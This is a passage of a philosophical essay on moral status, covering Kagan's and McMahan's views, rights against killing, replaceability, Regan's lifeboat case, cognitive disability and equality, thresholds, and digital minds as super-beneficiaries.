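| Kagan | 5 | 10 | 8 |
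| McMahan | 18 | 20 | 16 |

The scales differ, so only the figures within a row can be compared. A unitarian would help the dolphin both before and after the discovery, because it is suffering more. On Kagan's view, the woman has priority before the discovery and the dolphin after it. On McMahan's view, the dolphin has priority both times, and the discovery would change the decision only in a close case. If the woman's suffering were 9.5 units, for example, it would count as 19, which is between the dolphin's two figures.

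The change in Kagan's row is large partly because his view has only a few levels of status. If a species is near the top of its level, a small discovery about its mind could move it up to the next one and greatly increase the weight of its suffering. On a sliding scale, a small discovery would make only a small difference, and the weight would not jump at the point where a being becomes a person.

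Kagan would normally assign status by species or by some broader biological group, because people cannot study every animal they meet. But he allows exceptions for unusual individuals. He imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and begins to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer. It is still a dog, but he thinks it should now have the same status as we do.

The retriever's status rises because its mind has changed, whereas the discovery didn't change the dolphin's mind. If Kagan is right, and dolphins had these capacities all along, the dolphin's suffering always counted as 10, and the people who counted it as 5 were mistaken.

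## What personhood adds besides weight: rights, consent and the wrong of killing

With only a status multiplier, a person's suffering counts for more, but others may still hurt her whenever doing so prevents enough suffering elsewhere. Most people think a person also has a say in what happens to her, and rights that often forbid hurting her for this reason.

### What full moral status protects

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three protections that philosophers have included in full moral status. The main one is a very strong presumption against interfering with the being, for example by killing it, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help it, and some a strong reason to treat it fairly. For example, an aid worker should share out food fairly among hungry people, while a farmer needn't do the same when feeding hay to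 his cows.

Unlike most moral reasons, the presumption against interference applies even if the interference does no harm, and it rules some considerations out completely. For example, the pleasure a murderer would get from killing someone doesn't count in favour of the murder at all. The presumption may give way when a great many lives are at stake, but even then there is reason to regret the interference strongly. The reason to help is weaker, and many more things can outweigh it.

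### One person against five

Woollard (2021) illustrates this with a pair of cases in *'Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people' and the doing/allowing distinction*. In the first, Alice is driving five badly wounded strangers to hospital when she sees Victor drowning. If she stops for him, the five will die. It seems permissible to drive on. In the second case, Victor is safe on dry land, but Alice can get the five to hospital in time only by pushing him into the water. Pushing him seems wrong, although the result is the same, with one person dead and five alive.

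A heavier weight can't explain the difference, because it would apply to all six people, as it would in the case of the woman whose broken leg would save five others. A theory that forbids the push needs a constraint against killing Victor.

Woollard thinks there is such a constraint because Victor's body belongs to him, and it would hardly be his if other people were allowed to destroy it whenever that did more good. Alice's body belongs to her too, so she doesn't have to use it to help everyone in need. This is why, on Woollard's view, people are sometimes permitted to allow a harm that they aren't permitted to cause.

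Nozick based constraints on the capacity to shape one's life by an overall plan, which he thought gives a life its meaning. The Essential Scholars introduction to his work (2022) explains that constraints protect this capacity. Saving five strangers may do great good, but it isn't part of Victor's plan, and he gets nothing in return for his life.

### Replaceable animals

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended eating meat by saying, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." If nobody ate pigs, farmers wouldn't breed them. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the *replaceability argument*. It assumes that killing an animal does no overall harm if another animal with an equally pleasant life takes its place.

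Singer thinks this may be true of animals that are conscious but not self-aware. They want food or warmth now, but they have no wish to be alive next week that a painless death would frustrate. He compares them to receptacles for pleasant experiences. It doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as its contents pass to another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure can't exist outside a conscious being. Self-aware beings can want to go on living, and Singer thinks the birth of someone else doesn't make up for frustrating that desire.

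He doesn't think the argument excuses factory farms, where the animals' lives may not be worth living. He also points out that it would apply to humans with similar minds. Suppose parents could order a clone of their child, altered so that its mind never developed beyond an infant's. The clone would live happily until the child needed a new heart, and then doctors would painlessly kill it for its heart. The clones would have no happy lives at all without this practice, just as there would be fewer pigs if people didn't eat them. Anyone who defends meat this way has to accept the clones as well, unless they think humans matter more just for being human.

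Nozick replied differently to Stephen's argument. He imagined a couple who have an extra child only because they plan to eat it when it is three. Three good years may be better for the child than never existing, but once it exists, it has claims even against the people who created it. He thought animals might have such claims too, though weaker ones.

Singer's line between animals that are replaceable and those that are not is blurry. The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that a cow walking towards better grass wants something in the future, if only a few minutes away, and a farmer who kills her on the way frustrates that desire. Singer agreed, in a reply on the National Humanities Center website (2011), that animals differ by degrees in how far they anticipate the future, and said that judgments about killing should reflect this.

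The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised a more serious problem for Singer, who was then a preference utilitarian and so wanted to satisfy preferences as far as possible. On that view, other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why a newly created person's preferences couldn't outweigh it too, which would make persons replaceable as well.

Singer answered that there is no gain in creating a preference just to satisfy it. Nobody makes himself thirsty because there is plenty of water. On this view, an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. But Singer saw that this seems to imply it would have been better if nobody had been born, since everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied. To avoid that implication, he added that good lives also have a value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

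In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (2025), McMahan argues that this addition brings Hart's problem back. If the value of good lives can outweigh frustrated preferences, creating enough happy people could outweigh one person's desire to go on living. If it can't, having children is wrong after all. Singer needs this value to be strong enough to justify births without ever justifying a killing, and he doesn't explain how it could be. McMahan concludes that persons aren't replaceable in practice partly because there is a constraint against killing them.

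### What death takes away

McMahan also measures the loss in death differently. On his *time-relative interest account*, how bad death is for someone depends on how much good life she loses and on how strongly her mind now is connected to her mind later, by such things as memories, desires and intentions. The article *Severity and death* expresses this as a formula, roughly

b = w × r

where b is the badness of the death, w is the well-being lost and r is the strength of the connections.

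To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose each good year is worth 1 unit. A newborn who dies loses 80 years, but her connections to her later self are very weak, say 0.05, so her death scores 4. A 20-year-old who dies loses 60 years, but her connections are 0.8, so her death scores 48. This fits the common belief that it is worse to die at 20 than just after coming into existence.

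Most animals are only weakly connected to their own futures, so the account implies that they lose less by dying than we would expect from the number of years they lose. Beef cattle can live for 30 years or more, but farmers usually kill them at about three. McMahan thinks the account helps explain why many people object to the suffering on factory farms but accept the painless killing of animals that have lived well.

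Taken alone, the account goes wrong in some cases. Suppose an animal will soon die painlessly unless a vet treats it, and treatment would give it a few happy days, five years that are neither good nor bad, and then weeks of agony. Because the animal now has only a weak interest in avoiding such distant agony, the account could favour treatment. McMahan agrees that this is hard to accept. He suggests adding that there is a reason to prevent the later agony even if the animal has little present interest in avoiding it, just as there is a reason not to create an animal whose life would be miserable.

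### Is every murder equally wrong?

If the wrongness of killing depended only on what the victim loses, some murders would be much less serious than others. A 70-year-old with ten good years left and the same connections of 0.8 would lose 8 units, a sixth of what the 20-year-old loses, but few people think murdering her is a sixth as bad.

McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, discusses the *equal wrongness thesis*, which holds that how wrong it is to kill a person doesn't depend on how much she would lose, or on her age, intelligence or temperament. The only facts about her that matter are those that might make her liable to be killed or deserve it, such as her trying to murder someone. In an earlier book, McMahan had combined this thesis with the time-relative account. On the combined view, the wrongness of killing beings below a threshold of mental capacity depends on their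 interests, while every person above it is owed the same respect.

But McMahan came to seriously doubt the thesis. The amount of harm matters when the harm is pain, so it is odd that it stops mattering when the harm is death. It is also worse to make someone unconscious for a year than for a day. Death too takes away conscious life, so it seems that how much the victim loses should matter. A defender of the thesis could reply that a murderer takes all the life the victim has left, whether that is ten years or sixty. This explains why murder is so serious, but not really why taking ten years is as bad as taking sixty.

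People also seem to care about loss when someone has to die. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill hundreds of people, and a driver can divert it towards either a 20-year-old or a 90-year-old. Some people think the driver should toss a coin, but many would divert it towards the 90-year-old. This adds to the doubt about why loss should matter in killings that aren't wrong but not in wrongful ones. It doesn't contradict the thesis, which is about wrongful killings, because diverting the train may not be wrong.

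### The pig and the dying man

McMahan describes a case in which the potential victim with higher moral status would lose less by being killed. A 20-year-old woman will die unless she gets an organ transplant within twelve hours. Surgeons could take the organ from a young pig that would otherwise live for another ten years, or they could secretly kill a terminally ill man who has at most a few days to live and take his. The man has no friends or relatives and no important project to finish. He could legally agree to die to save her, but he refuses. His organ is slightly more likely to work than the pig's.

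McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill the pig, even though he thinks its interest in living is stronger than the man's, despite its mind being less connected over time. The size of the pig's loss therefore doesn't explain his view. Suppose the man has three days left and the pig has 3,650. If a day of the pig's life is a tenth as good as a day of the man's, and its weaker connections reduce its loss to a tenth of that, the pig still loses the equivalent of 36.5 of the man's days, while he loses only 3. A status multiplier would have to be over 12 to favour the man, or nearly 900 if he had an hour to live.

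According to McMahan, killing a person without his consent is wrong because it fails to respect him as well as depriving him of future life. This seems right, but other features of the case could also affect our judgment. For example, patients would be terrified of hospitals if they learned that surgeons secretly killed people, so we have to imagine that nobody will ever find out.

It also matters that the man refuses. If he agreed, the main objection to using his organ would disappear, and it might be better to take his than to kill a pig with ten years ahead of it. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because a dying baby can't refuse, and most people would object at least as strongly to killing the baby. McMahan's view gives newborns a lower status than adults, so he would find that objection harder to explain.

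His earlier doubts about whether all killings are equally wrong also make the case less clear. He had suggested that killing someone to save another person doesn't seem as wrong as an ordinary killing if the victim would have died within an hour, or perhaps even a day. It isn't obvious why a few days should be so different.

### Kantianism for people, and rights for animals

Under Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", the surgeons may kill the pig if the woman gains more than the pig loses, but may not kill the dying man. This view is often said to match common sense, and *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes psychologists' tests of that claim.

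Nozick worried that "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" might give people too much protection. It wouldn't let anyone cause one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from terrible suffering. He also worried that it gives animals too little. If people always gained more from sacrificing an animal than the animal lost, the view would allow them to sacrifice animals almost without limit.

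The view also needs to explain why constraints protect only people. Most animals have separate lives, as people do, so the separateness of lives would not explain it. Woollard thinks that at least some animals' bodies belong to them, so that there are constraints against harming them, though weaker than those against harming persons. McMahan likewise thinks that the strength of a constraint depends on the animal's moral status. On his view, it might be wrong to kill one animal to save another that has only slightly more to lose, but permissible to kill it to save two.

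Tom Regan held that every subject of a life has equal value and the same right not to be treated as a mere resource, so he wanted to abolish all harmful experiments on animals, however useful.

Regan's own lifeboat example has caused trouble for this view ever since. Four ordinary adults and a dog are in a boat that can hold only four, and all will die unless one goes overboard. Regan said it should be the dog. Abbate explains in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that Regan thought death harms its victim by ending her opportunities for satisfaction, and that an adult human has more of these than a dog. Under his *worse-off principle*, when innocent beings will suffer harm whatever we do, we should prevent the greatest harm to any one of them, even if many others suffer lesser harms. Regan accepted that this would allow throwing a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. He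 added that it would also allow throwing a million humans overboard to save a dog, if the dog had more to lose.

Singer asked how Regan could accept this and still oppose every animal experiment. In a 1985 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Regan answered that experimenters force animals to face dangers they would otherwise avoid, whereas the dog in the lifeboat was already in as much danger as everyone else. Singer then imagined a deadly virus that infects both dogs and humans, and a cure that scientists can find only through fatal experiments on some of the victims. The dogs are already in danger, so Regan's reasoning seems to allow experiments on even a million dogs to save one human. A utilitarian would object at a much smaller number, because utilitarians add the dogs' losses together.

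Regan could have given a better answer. The experiment works only by using the dogs' bodies, whereas the people in the boat need space and would be just as well off if the dog had never come aboard. So a right not to be treated as a resource could forbid the experiment without forbidding people to throw the dog overboard. But this answer wouldn't make it any easier to accept the death of a million dogs in the lifeboat case.

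Critics disagree about what Regan should give up. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, thinks Regan should stop claiming that all subjects of a life have equal worth. Abbate thinks Regan should stop ranking lives, because oppressed people often have fewer opportunities for satisfaction, so a ranking that favours humans over dogs would also favour privileged people over oppressed people. Without a ranking, though, the fair solution might be to draw lots and give the dog the same chance as everyone else.

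### Refusing relief and choosing to suffer

The dying man's refusal matters because a person can often decide what others may do to them. This affects how people should respond to suffering even when nobody else stands to gain.

Suppose a woman, a seven-year-old boy and a dog are in equal pain after operations. An injection would stop the pain but make them sleepy for hours. The woman refuses it because her sister is visiting for one afternoon and she wants to be awake. The boy refuses because he hates needles, and the dog struggles. The woman should be free to go without the injection, but the boy's parents and the dog's owner may reasonably insist on it.

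The woman's pain is as bad as the boy's and counts for as much, but the decision is hers. The boy is less protected, but not because he has a lower status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually grant a seven-year-old full moral status and still think adults may sometimes overrule him for his own good, which is called *paternalism*. So full moral status isn't enough to give someone the final say over her own life; she must also be able to understand the choice.

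A person's refusal can make an act wrong even if the act would benefit them. McMahan imagines someone who knows her future will contain much more bad than good but wants to live anyway. A painless death might be better for her, but killing her would still wrong her. A vet who puts down a dog with an equally bleak future doesn't override such a decision, because the dog has never made one.

People can also agree to suffer for something they care about. A woman whose father died of a disease may volunteer for a painful trial of a new treatment. Her consent permits researchers to cause her pain that they could not impose on someone who had refused. A monkey can't consent, so researchers would need some other justification for causing it the same pain.

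When a patient is unconscious and a doctor can't ask for her consent, McMahan thinks it is permissible to save her life in a way that will cause her great suffering, provided that the good in the rest of her life outweighs it. Some philosophers would allow people to impose suffering without consent only to prevent a greater harm, never just to provide a benefit. McMahan suspects this restriction seems attractive because it is hard to know what would benefit someone else. That difficulty is a good reason to ask a patient who can answer, since a nurse might never guess how much the patient values an afternoon with her sister.

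### Why does status matter more for killing than for pain?

McMahan thinks that killing an animal may be much less wrong than killing a person, even if the animal has as strong an interest in living as the person does. Yet he finds it hard to believe that an animal's suffering matters much less than a person's. He doesn't know why moral status should affect the wrong of killing so much more than the wrong of causing pain.

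If anything, we might expect the opposite, since death mainly deprives someone of happiness, and people tend to think it is worse to make her suffer than to deprive her of an equal amount of happiness.

McMahan doubts that killing is special merely because it destroys the being that has moral status. If someone's life would otherwise be full of suffering, and death isn't against her will, ending her life may be good for her and not violate her status.

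Killing a person may be worse than killing an animal partly because it goes against her will. If she wants to live, killing her overrides every plan she has for the future, and most animals have few plans to override. This difference may not apply to suffering, since a person and a dog with kidney stones both just want the pain to stop.

McMahan's examples also differ in that the surgeons in the transplant case have to kill someone, while the stranger in the kidney-stone case only has to decide whom to help. A fair comparison of killing and pain would have the stranger *cause* that agony, either in McMahan or in a dog, to spare five others the same agony. Many people would think it much worse to do this to McMahan. If they are right, status makes a large difference to pain too, but by giving persons stronger rights rather than by making their pain count for more. This may explain only part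 of the puzzle, since McMahan's doubts are about causing pain as well as relieving it.

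## Equality among persons, and minds above the human level

Kagan and McMahan both think persons have a higher moral status than animals because of what their minds can do. But people's minds differ too. If a woman counts for more than a dog because she can reason and plan, someone who reasons and plans much better should count for more than she does. By the same reasoning, a newborn baby, who can't plan anything, should count for less than the woman, and perhaps for less than the dog.

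Hardly anyone accepts these conclusions. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls the difficulty the *Singer Problem*, because Singer pointed it out. A solution would have to rank humans above other animals for their superior mental capacities, but give all human persons the same status even though their capacities differ. Arneson compares this to a theory on which taller beings count for more, and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. Anyone who holds that theory has to explain why someone seven feet tall doesn't outrank someone barely over six.

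Singer avoids the problem by giving every sentient being the same status. But Arneson doubts that this rules out elitism. A creative genius may have richer interests than an average person, just as an average person has richer interests than a baboon. Richer interests give the genius no advantage if only the amount of pleasure matters, but if great intellectual achievements matter far more than anything else, equal consideration of interests could leave most people with very little.

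### Humans who are not persons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term *radical cognitive disability* for a disability, present from birth or early life, that limits or prevents the development of capacities such as self-consciousness or practical rationality. Establishing that a particular human has such a disability is very hard, and the philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone does. McMahan replied that because brains develop gradually, development very likely stopped in some people before these capacities appeared.

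Philosophers often call infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities "marginal cases" when comparing them with animals. Some critics find the comparison offensive, though the philosophers who first made it wanted to help the animals. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, notes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human, but nobody suggests killing a human with lower mental capacities than the chimpanzee's, even to save several people. McMahan thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference, and that people who campaign for the rights of severely disabled humans should therefore become vegetarians.

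Someone could also respond to the comparison by lowering the humans' moral status. To avoid this, philosophers have looked for something besides present capacities that could raise that status.

Potential is the obvious candidate for what gives babies their moral status. A newborn can't reason yet, but she will, and injuring her brain is wrong partly because it will harm the adult she becomes. If someone kills her, however, there will be no such adult. McMahan asks why the wrongness of killing a being should depend on a nature that it will have only if nobody kills it.

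McMahan also updates an example of Tooley's. Suppose a gene therapy would make a kitten grow up to be rational, and a vet who has just given it to a kitten can still reverse it. McMahan sees no more reason to leave the therapy in place than there was to give it, and no more reason than before not to kill the kitten. Someone who thinks potential matters morally may disagree about the killing, since the kitten can now become rational, as a newborn baby can. But potential can't raise the moral status of people with radical cognitive disabilities if they lack it.

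Basing equal status on membership of the human species would include everyone. The philosopher Rahul Kumar holds that the respect we owe a living thing depends on the life characteristic of its species. Humans characteristically become rational, so we owe the same respect to a human who never will. McMahan doesn't see how the nature of some individuals could determine how we should treat others who lack that nature. Suppose dogs evolved until nearly all of them were as intelligent as Kagan's poetry-writing retriever. On Kumar's view, a dog born among them with an ordinary dog's mind would then seem to have our status, even if it was no different from a dog alive today.

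Kumar could say instead that every human is internally directed towards rationality, perhaps by the human genome. McMahan answers that this makes too much depend on the cause of a disability. If something stopped a child's normal genes from working, she might count as our equal, while a child with defective genes would not, even if he had greater mental capacities.

The philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas are more confident that all humans are equal than they are in any argument against it. That may be a good reason to keep believing in equality, but it doesn't explain what makes humans equal.

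Kittay defends the status of people with severe cognitive disabilities by appealing to human relationships. A disabled child is somebody's daughter, and her parents have special reasons to care for her. But as McMahan notes, most people think society should pay for life-saving treatment even for severely disabled people who have no living relatives. Anyone who agrees must think that strangers have a reason to help that doesn't come from family ties.

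Kagan adds that it matters what someone *could have been*. Ouyang gives the example of Tom, whom a car accident left cognitively impaired ten years ago. If the impairment is so severe that Tom is no longer a person, he still has what Kagan calls *modal personhood*, because he could have been a person now. Kagan thinks this raises the status of a being whose actual capacities already give it some moral status. Severely impaired humans would therefore count for more than animals with similar minds, but for less than ordinary adults. Kagan admits that most people will find this hard to accept, at least at first.

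McMahan's kitten is a problem here too, since with the right gene therapy it could have been a person. Kagan thinks modal personhood comes in degrees, so he could reply that Tom came much closer to being one. But McMahan also imagines a human born without some of the genes that a normal human brain needs, who could have been a person only through the same kind of therapy as the kitten. Modal personhood can raise her status only if such a remote possibility is enough, and in that case it raises the kitten's status as well.

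### A line above which differences stop mattering

None of these ideas explains why a genius doesn't outrank an ordinary adult. The usual explanation is that status stops rising once a being's capacities pass a threshold. Rawls called being past the threshold a *range property*. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close to the edge. In the same way, everyone who has the two moral powers to a sufficient degree would be equally a person.

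Arneson objects that people differ in how well they work out what is fair and in how committed they are to doing it. Rawls doesn't say how much of these abilities is enough, or give a plausible reason why having more of them makes no further difference.

A property that doesn't come in degrees would avoid this objection. Frankfurt's second-order volitions look promising, since a being either has one or doesn't. But Arneson imagines deer that, when in heat, briefly wish their desire to graze would go away. They never reflect on the wish or act on it. It would be absurd to call these deer persons when they are otherwise just like other deer. A more impressive capacity, such as reflecting well on one's desires, would be a better basis for status, but it comes in degrees.

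The threshold is also hard to place. McMahan points out that a threshold low enough to include very young children should also include some animals, such as chimpanzees, while one high enough to exclude all animals also excludes young children.

He suggests using two thresholds instead. Below the lower one, we may sacrifice one being's interests whenever that does more good overall. Above the higher one, all persons have equal and very strong protection. Between them, a being's protection grows with its mental capacities, so a child approaches equality gradually. Chimpanzees and many people with radical cognitive disabilities would be between the two thresholds.

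This makes the change at the upper line smaller, but McMahan still sees a problem. If the line is to matter morally, it seems that nobody may sacrifice a person just above it to save beings just below it, however many there are, even though their minds differ only very slightly. He concludes that our belief in equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations".

### Is the line arbitrary?

The philosopher Rainer Ebert, among others, argued in 2018 that any threshold of mental capacity for being a person is arbitrary. If a being needs 5 units of some capacity to qualify, nobody seems able to explain why 5 is enough and 4.9 is not.

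Many philosophers reply that the threshold is merely vague. No particular height separates tall people from others, but some people are clearly tall. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) rejects this reply for two reasons. First, a vague threshold has a grey area, and where that area begins and ends seems just as arbitrary. Second, although vagueness is harmless when a parent tells a child to play outside until dark, far more depends on whether a being has the status of a person.

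The first reason isn't decisive, because the edges of the grey area may be vague too. For example, nobody can say which grain of sand turns a pile into a borderline heap. The second reason is stronger, because even if vagueness is unavoidable, it is hard to justify treating two beings very differently when their minds are almost the same.

The paper draws a comparison with water, which freezes at a definite temperature even though temperature comes in degrees. Physical laws explain why a small drop in temperature can turn water to ice, but no similar law explains why a small gain in reasoning ability should greatly increase a being's moral status.

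The paper's solution is to keep the threshold but make it matter less. Crossing it should raise a being's status only moderately, and any large difference in status between two beings should come mainly from the difference in their capacities. In the paper's example, the threshold is 5, and a dolphin has a capacity of 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. On the view the paper rejects, the dolphin has a status of 4, while the child and the adult both have 10.

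Suppose we reduce the child's status to 6. If all persons are equal, the adult's status must also be 6, so both count for only moderately more than the dolphin. If we put the adult back at 10, adults count for more than three-year-olds. So we can't consistently believe both that all persons are equal and that persons count for far more than every animal. The paper keeps equality and gives up the large gap.

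This conclusion is less radical than it sounds, because it applies mainly to animals near the threshold, such as dolphins and great apes. A mouse could still have a much lower status than any person. People who believe in a large gap could also reject the assumption that a small difference in capacity never justifies a large difference in status, though they would have to explain why.

### How many levels can people use?

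Kagan recognizes only a few levels of moral status and puts all ordinary adults on the same one, because he thinks moral rules have to suit people's limitations, an approach he calls *practical realism*. Differences in capacity don't affect status within any level, so small differences between fish don't matter either. This makes his view less suspicious than one that ignored such differences only within the range that happens to be normal for humans.

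He compares this to a rule against harming innocent people. In a few cases breaking the rule might do slightly more good, but people are bad at recognising those cases, so a simple rule is better. By the same reasoning, even many severely impaired humans might share the status of ordinary adults. People can't reliably tell who falls just short of being a person, and they may be unable to bring themselves to treat impaired humans as no better than animals with similar minds.

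Ouyang objects that equality would then depend on the limitations of whoever is judging. He imagines aliens who can reliably use more than 100,000 levels of status. They notice that Peter's mental capacities are slightly greater than Luka's, so they give Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka 1. Humans give both men a status of 1. A doctor can save only one of them, and living on is worth 1 unit to Peter and 1.05 to Luka.

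| | Peter | Luka | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human levels | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.05 × 1 = 1.05 | Luka |
| Alien levels | 1 × 1.1 = 1.1 | 1.05 × 1 = 1.05 | Peter |

Practical realism seems to make both answers correct. Ouyang adds that humans may one day be as discerning as the aliens, in which case ordinary adults would no longer be equal.

Kagan could accept that different communities need different rules, as a hospital and a battlefield do. That is sensible for rules, but it makes equality fragile. Most people think Peter and Luka are equal because of something about the two men, not because others would find it too hard to rank them. Kagan's other suggestion is that their status does differ, but so slightly that we can ignore it. He finds this fairly satisfactory but knows that many people won't.

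### Could anything count for more than a person?

If greater capacities can raise a being's status, a being with much greater capacities than ours might have a higher status than we do. Kagan accepts this possibility, which he finds humbling but not troubling, and says we might have to add a few levels to the hierarchy if we met such "superior beings."

In *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than personhood. He treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can reason about how to act and can hold others to account, however well it does so. Improving someone's reasoning would presumably produce "an enhanced person", not a being with a higher status. He also finds the idea of a higher threshold unconvincing unless someone can describe what it would be like.

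Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, points out that beings can have equal moral status within a range even if there is a higher range. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, uses Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Above a strong threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements don't change it, but a very large one might. A language school uses a weak threshold when it puts students with somewhat different abilities in the same intermediate class but moves the best into an advanced one. All humans could likewise have equal status even if a higher status is possible.

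Another objection is that persons are already inviolable, so nobody could be more so. McMahan replies that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people think it can be permissible to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to save a great many others. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 people. A being with a higher status might have a higher threshold, so that we may not kill it to save 1,000 people but may kill it to save 10,000. This describes what a higher status would involve, but not what would give a being that status.

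Agar thinks we shouldn't expect to know what capacity would give a being a higher moral status than persons have. If it is a kind of reasoning that we lack, we can't fully understand it, because anyone who did would have it. We might have to defer to smarter beings, as Agar defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. He expects them to find a higher status because we already know of three, those of rocks (which is zero), sentient animals and persons. He thinks it would be surprising if there were no others in the vast range of possible minds above ours.

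Three examples, one of them a rock, are not much evidence. The comparison with mathematicians is also less reassuring than it looks, because mathematicians gain nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1, while superior beings would be judging their own privileges. Agar assumes these beings are sincere, but Ouyang's Chinese emperors may also have sincerely believed that they deserved their wealth.

Agar concludes that we shouldn't create *post-persons*, beings with a higher moral status than persons. Humans experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and he thinks post-persons might be equally justified in experimenting on us. Such experiments would leave us worse off even if post-persons did nothing wrong. Readers who think the experiments on monkeys are wrong can reject the argument's premise that they are justified.

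Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, gives two other replies. First, humans have made monkeys worse off partly by mistreating them, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us as morality requires, which might include compensating us. Second, even if we were worse off overall, the post-persons' own lives might be good enough to justify creating them. Douglas imagines a godlike observer of a world with animals but no persons. Adding persons would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't clear that adding them would be wrong.

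### Minds that gain more and minds that count for more

A being could also take priority over us without having a higher status. Nozick imagined *utility monsters*, which gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to such a monster because that would increase total welfare, even though each unit of the monster's welfare counts for no more than a unit of anyone else's.

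Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish *super-beneficiaries*, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, from *super-patients*, which have superhuman moral status. They mainly discuss super-beneficiaries because the possibility of super-patients is more controversial.

Suppose a city has some spare electricity, which could heat a woman's home or power one of two digital minds. Heating would benefit the woman by 5 units. The first mind has the same status as she does but would gain 500 units, so it is a super-beneficiary. The second would gain only 5 units but has a status multiplier of 3, so it is a super-patient. If we add up welfare weighted by status, each mind has a stronger claim than the woman:

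| | Benefit | Status multiplier | Weighted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Super-beneficiary | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Super-patient | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Now suppose that all three are in pain that is 10 units bad for each, and we can relieve only one of them. The super-beneficiary has no priority over the woman, because relief would benefit both equally. The super-patient's pain counts as 30, so it takes priority. A unitarian would agree about the super-beneficiary in both cases but would deny that a super-patient could exist.

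Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, assuming such minds can have moral status. Computer hardware can send signals much faster than nerves, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Its designers might also make its pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom suspect that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much.

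Digital minds might also need little energy to run. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that they conflate outweighing a human by number with outweighing her by gaining more individually. Ten minds may have a stronger claim than one person simply because there are ten of them, even if none of them gains more than she does. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks we shouldn't add up different individuals' claims.

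Designers could create a mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars. That desire would already be satisfied. If welfare consists in satisfied desires, this benefits the mind, but it is hard to say how much. Economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Multiplying all the numbers by ten doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so its choices alone can't show that it wants something ten times as much as a human does.

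Constraints could protect the woman from being killed for a super-beneficiary's sake, but they wouldn't determine who gets the electricity. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think super-beneficiaries are a problem for most moral theories, not only utilitarianism. Even if nobody violated a human's rights, such minds could have stronger claims to public aid and scarce resources, which might leave much less for humans.

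## Arguments for and against widening the moral circle

Recognising new kinds of beings can leave less for those who already count, and they may want to know why they should accept that. If digital minds had a claim to a city's electricity, for example, there would be less of it for people.

A person's or society's *moral circle* is the set of beings they treat as having moral status. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that people's benevolence extends at first only to their families, then to a class, a nation and all humanity, and finally to animals. Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) made the image famous. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, say that a community's circle has expanded if the community gives more consideration to some beings that used to get less than full consideration. This definition doesn't assume that expansion is an improvement, so someone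 can agree that a circle has expanded and still think that was a mistake.

### Consistency

The most common argument for a wider circle is that we should treat like cases alike:

1. If a trait gives us a reason to treat one being in a certain way, it gives us the same reason with any other being that has it, unless some other difference between them matters.
2. A child's ability to feel pain gives us a reason not to hurt her.
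3. Dogs can feel pain too.
4. So we have a reason not to hurt dogs, unless some other difference matters.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, but people disagree about which other differences matter. Singer thinks species, like race, doesn't matter. In a passage reprinted in Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he writes that the circle should keep growing until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

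Singer also thinks reasoning helps explain why the circle has grown. Humans inherited from earlier social mammals a tendency to help relatives and companions. But people who live together have to justify their actions to one another, and "it's good for me" won't persuade anyone else, so they have to give reasons that a disinterested person could accept. Once they are used to doing this, they can ask why only their own group's interests should count. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who start reasoning can't choose where it will take them.

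But people could stop widening the moral circle before it includes every being that can suffer. They have to justify themselves to their neighbours partly because neighbours, unlike hens, can object. They can also consistently favour their own group, provided they accept that members of other groups may favour theirs.

The philosopher James Rachels gave the consistency argument a more general basis he called *moral individualism*, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends a version that also allows for special relationships, such as between parent and child, but still holds that the basic reasons not to kill or harm an individual come from its own characteristics.

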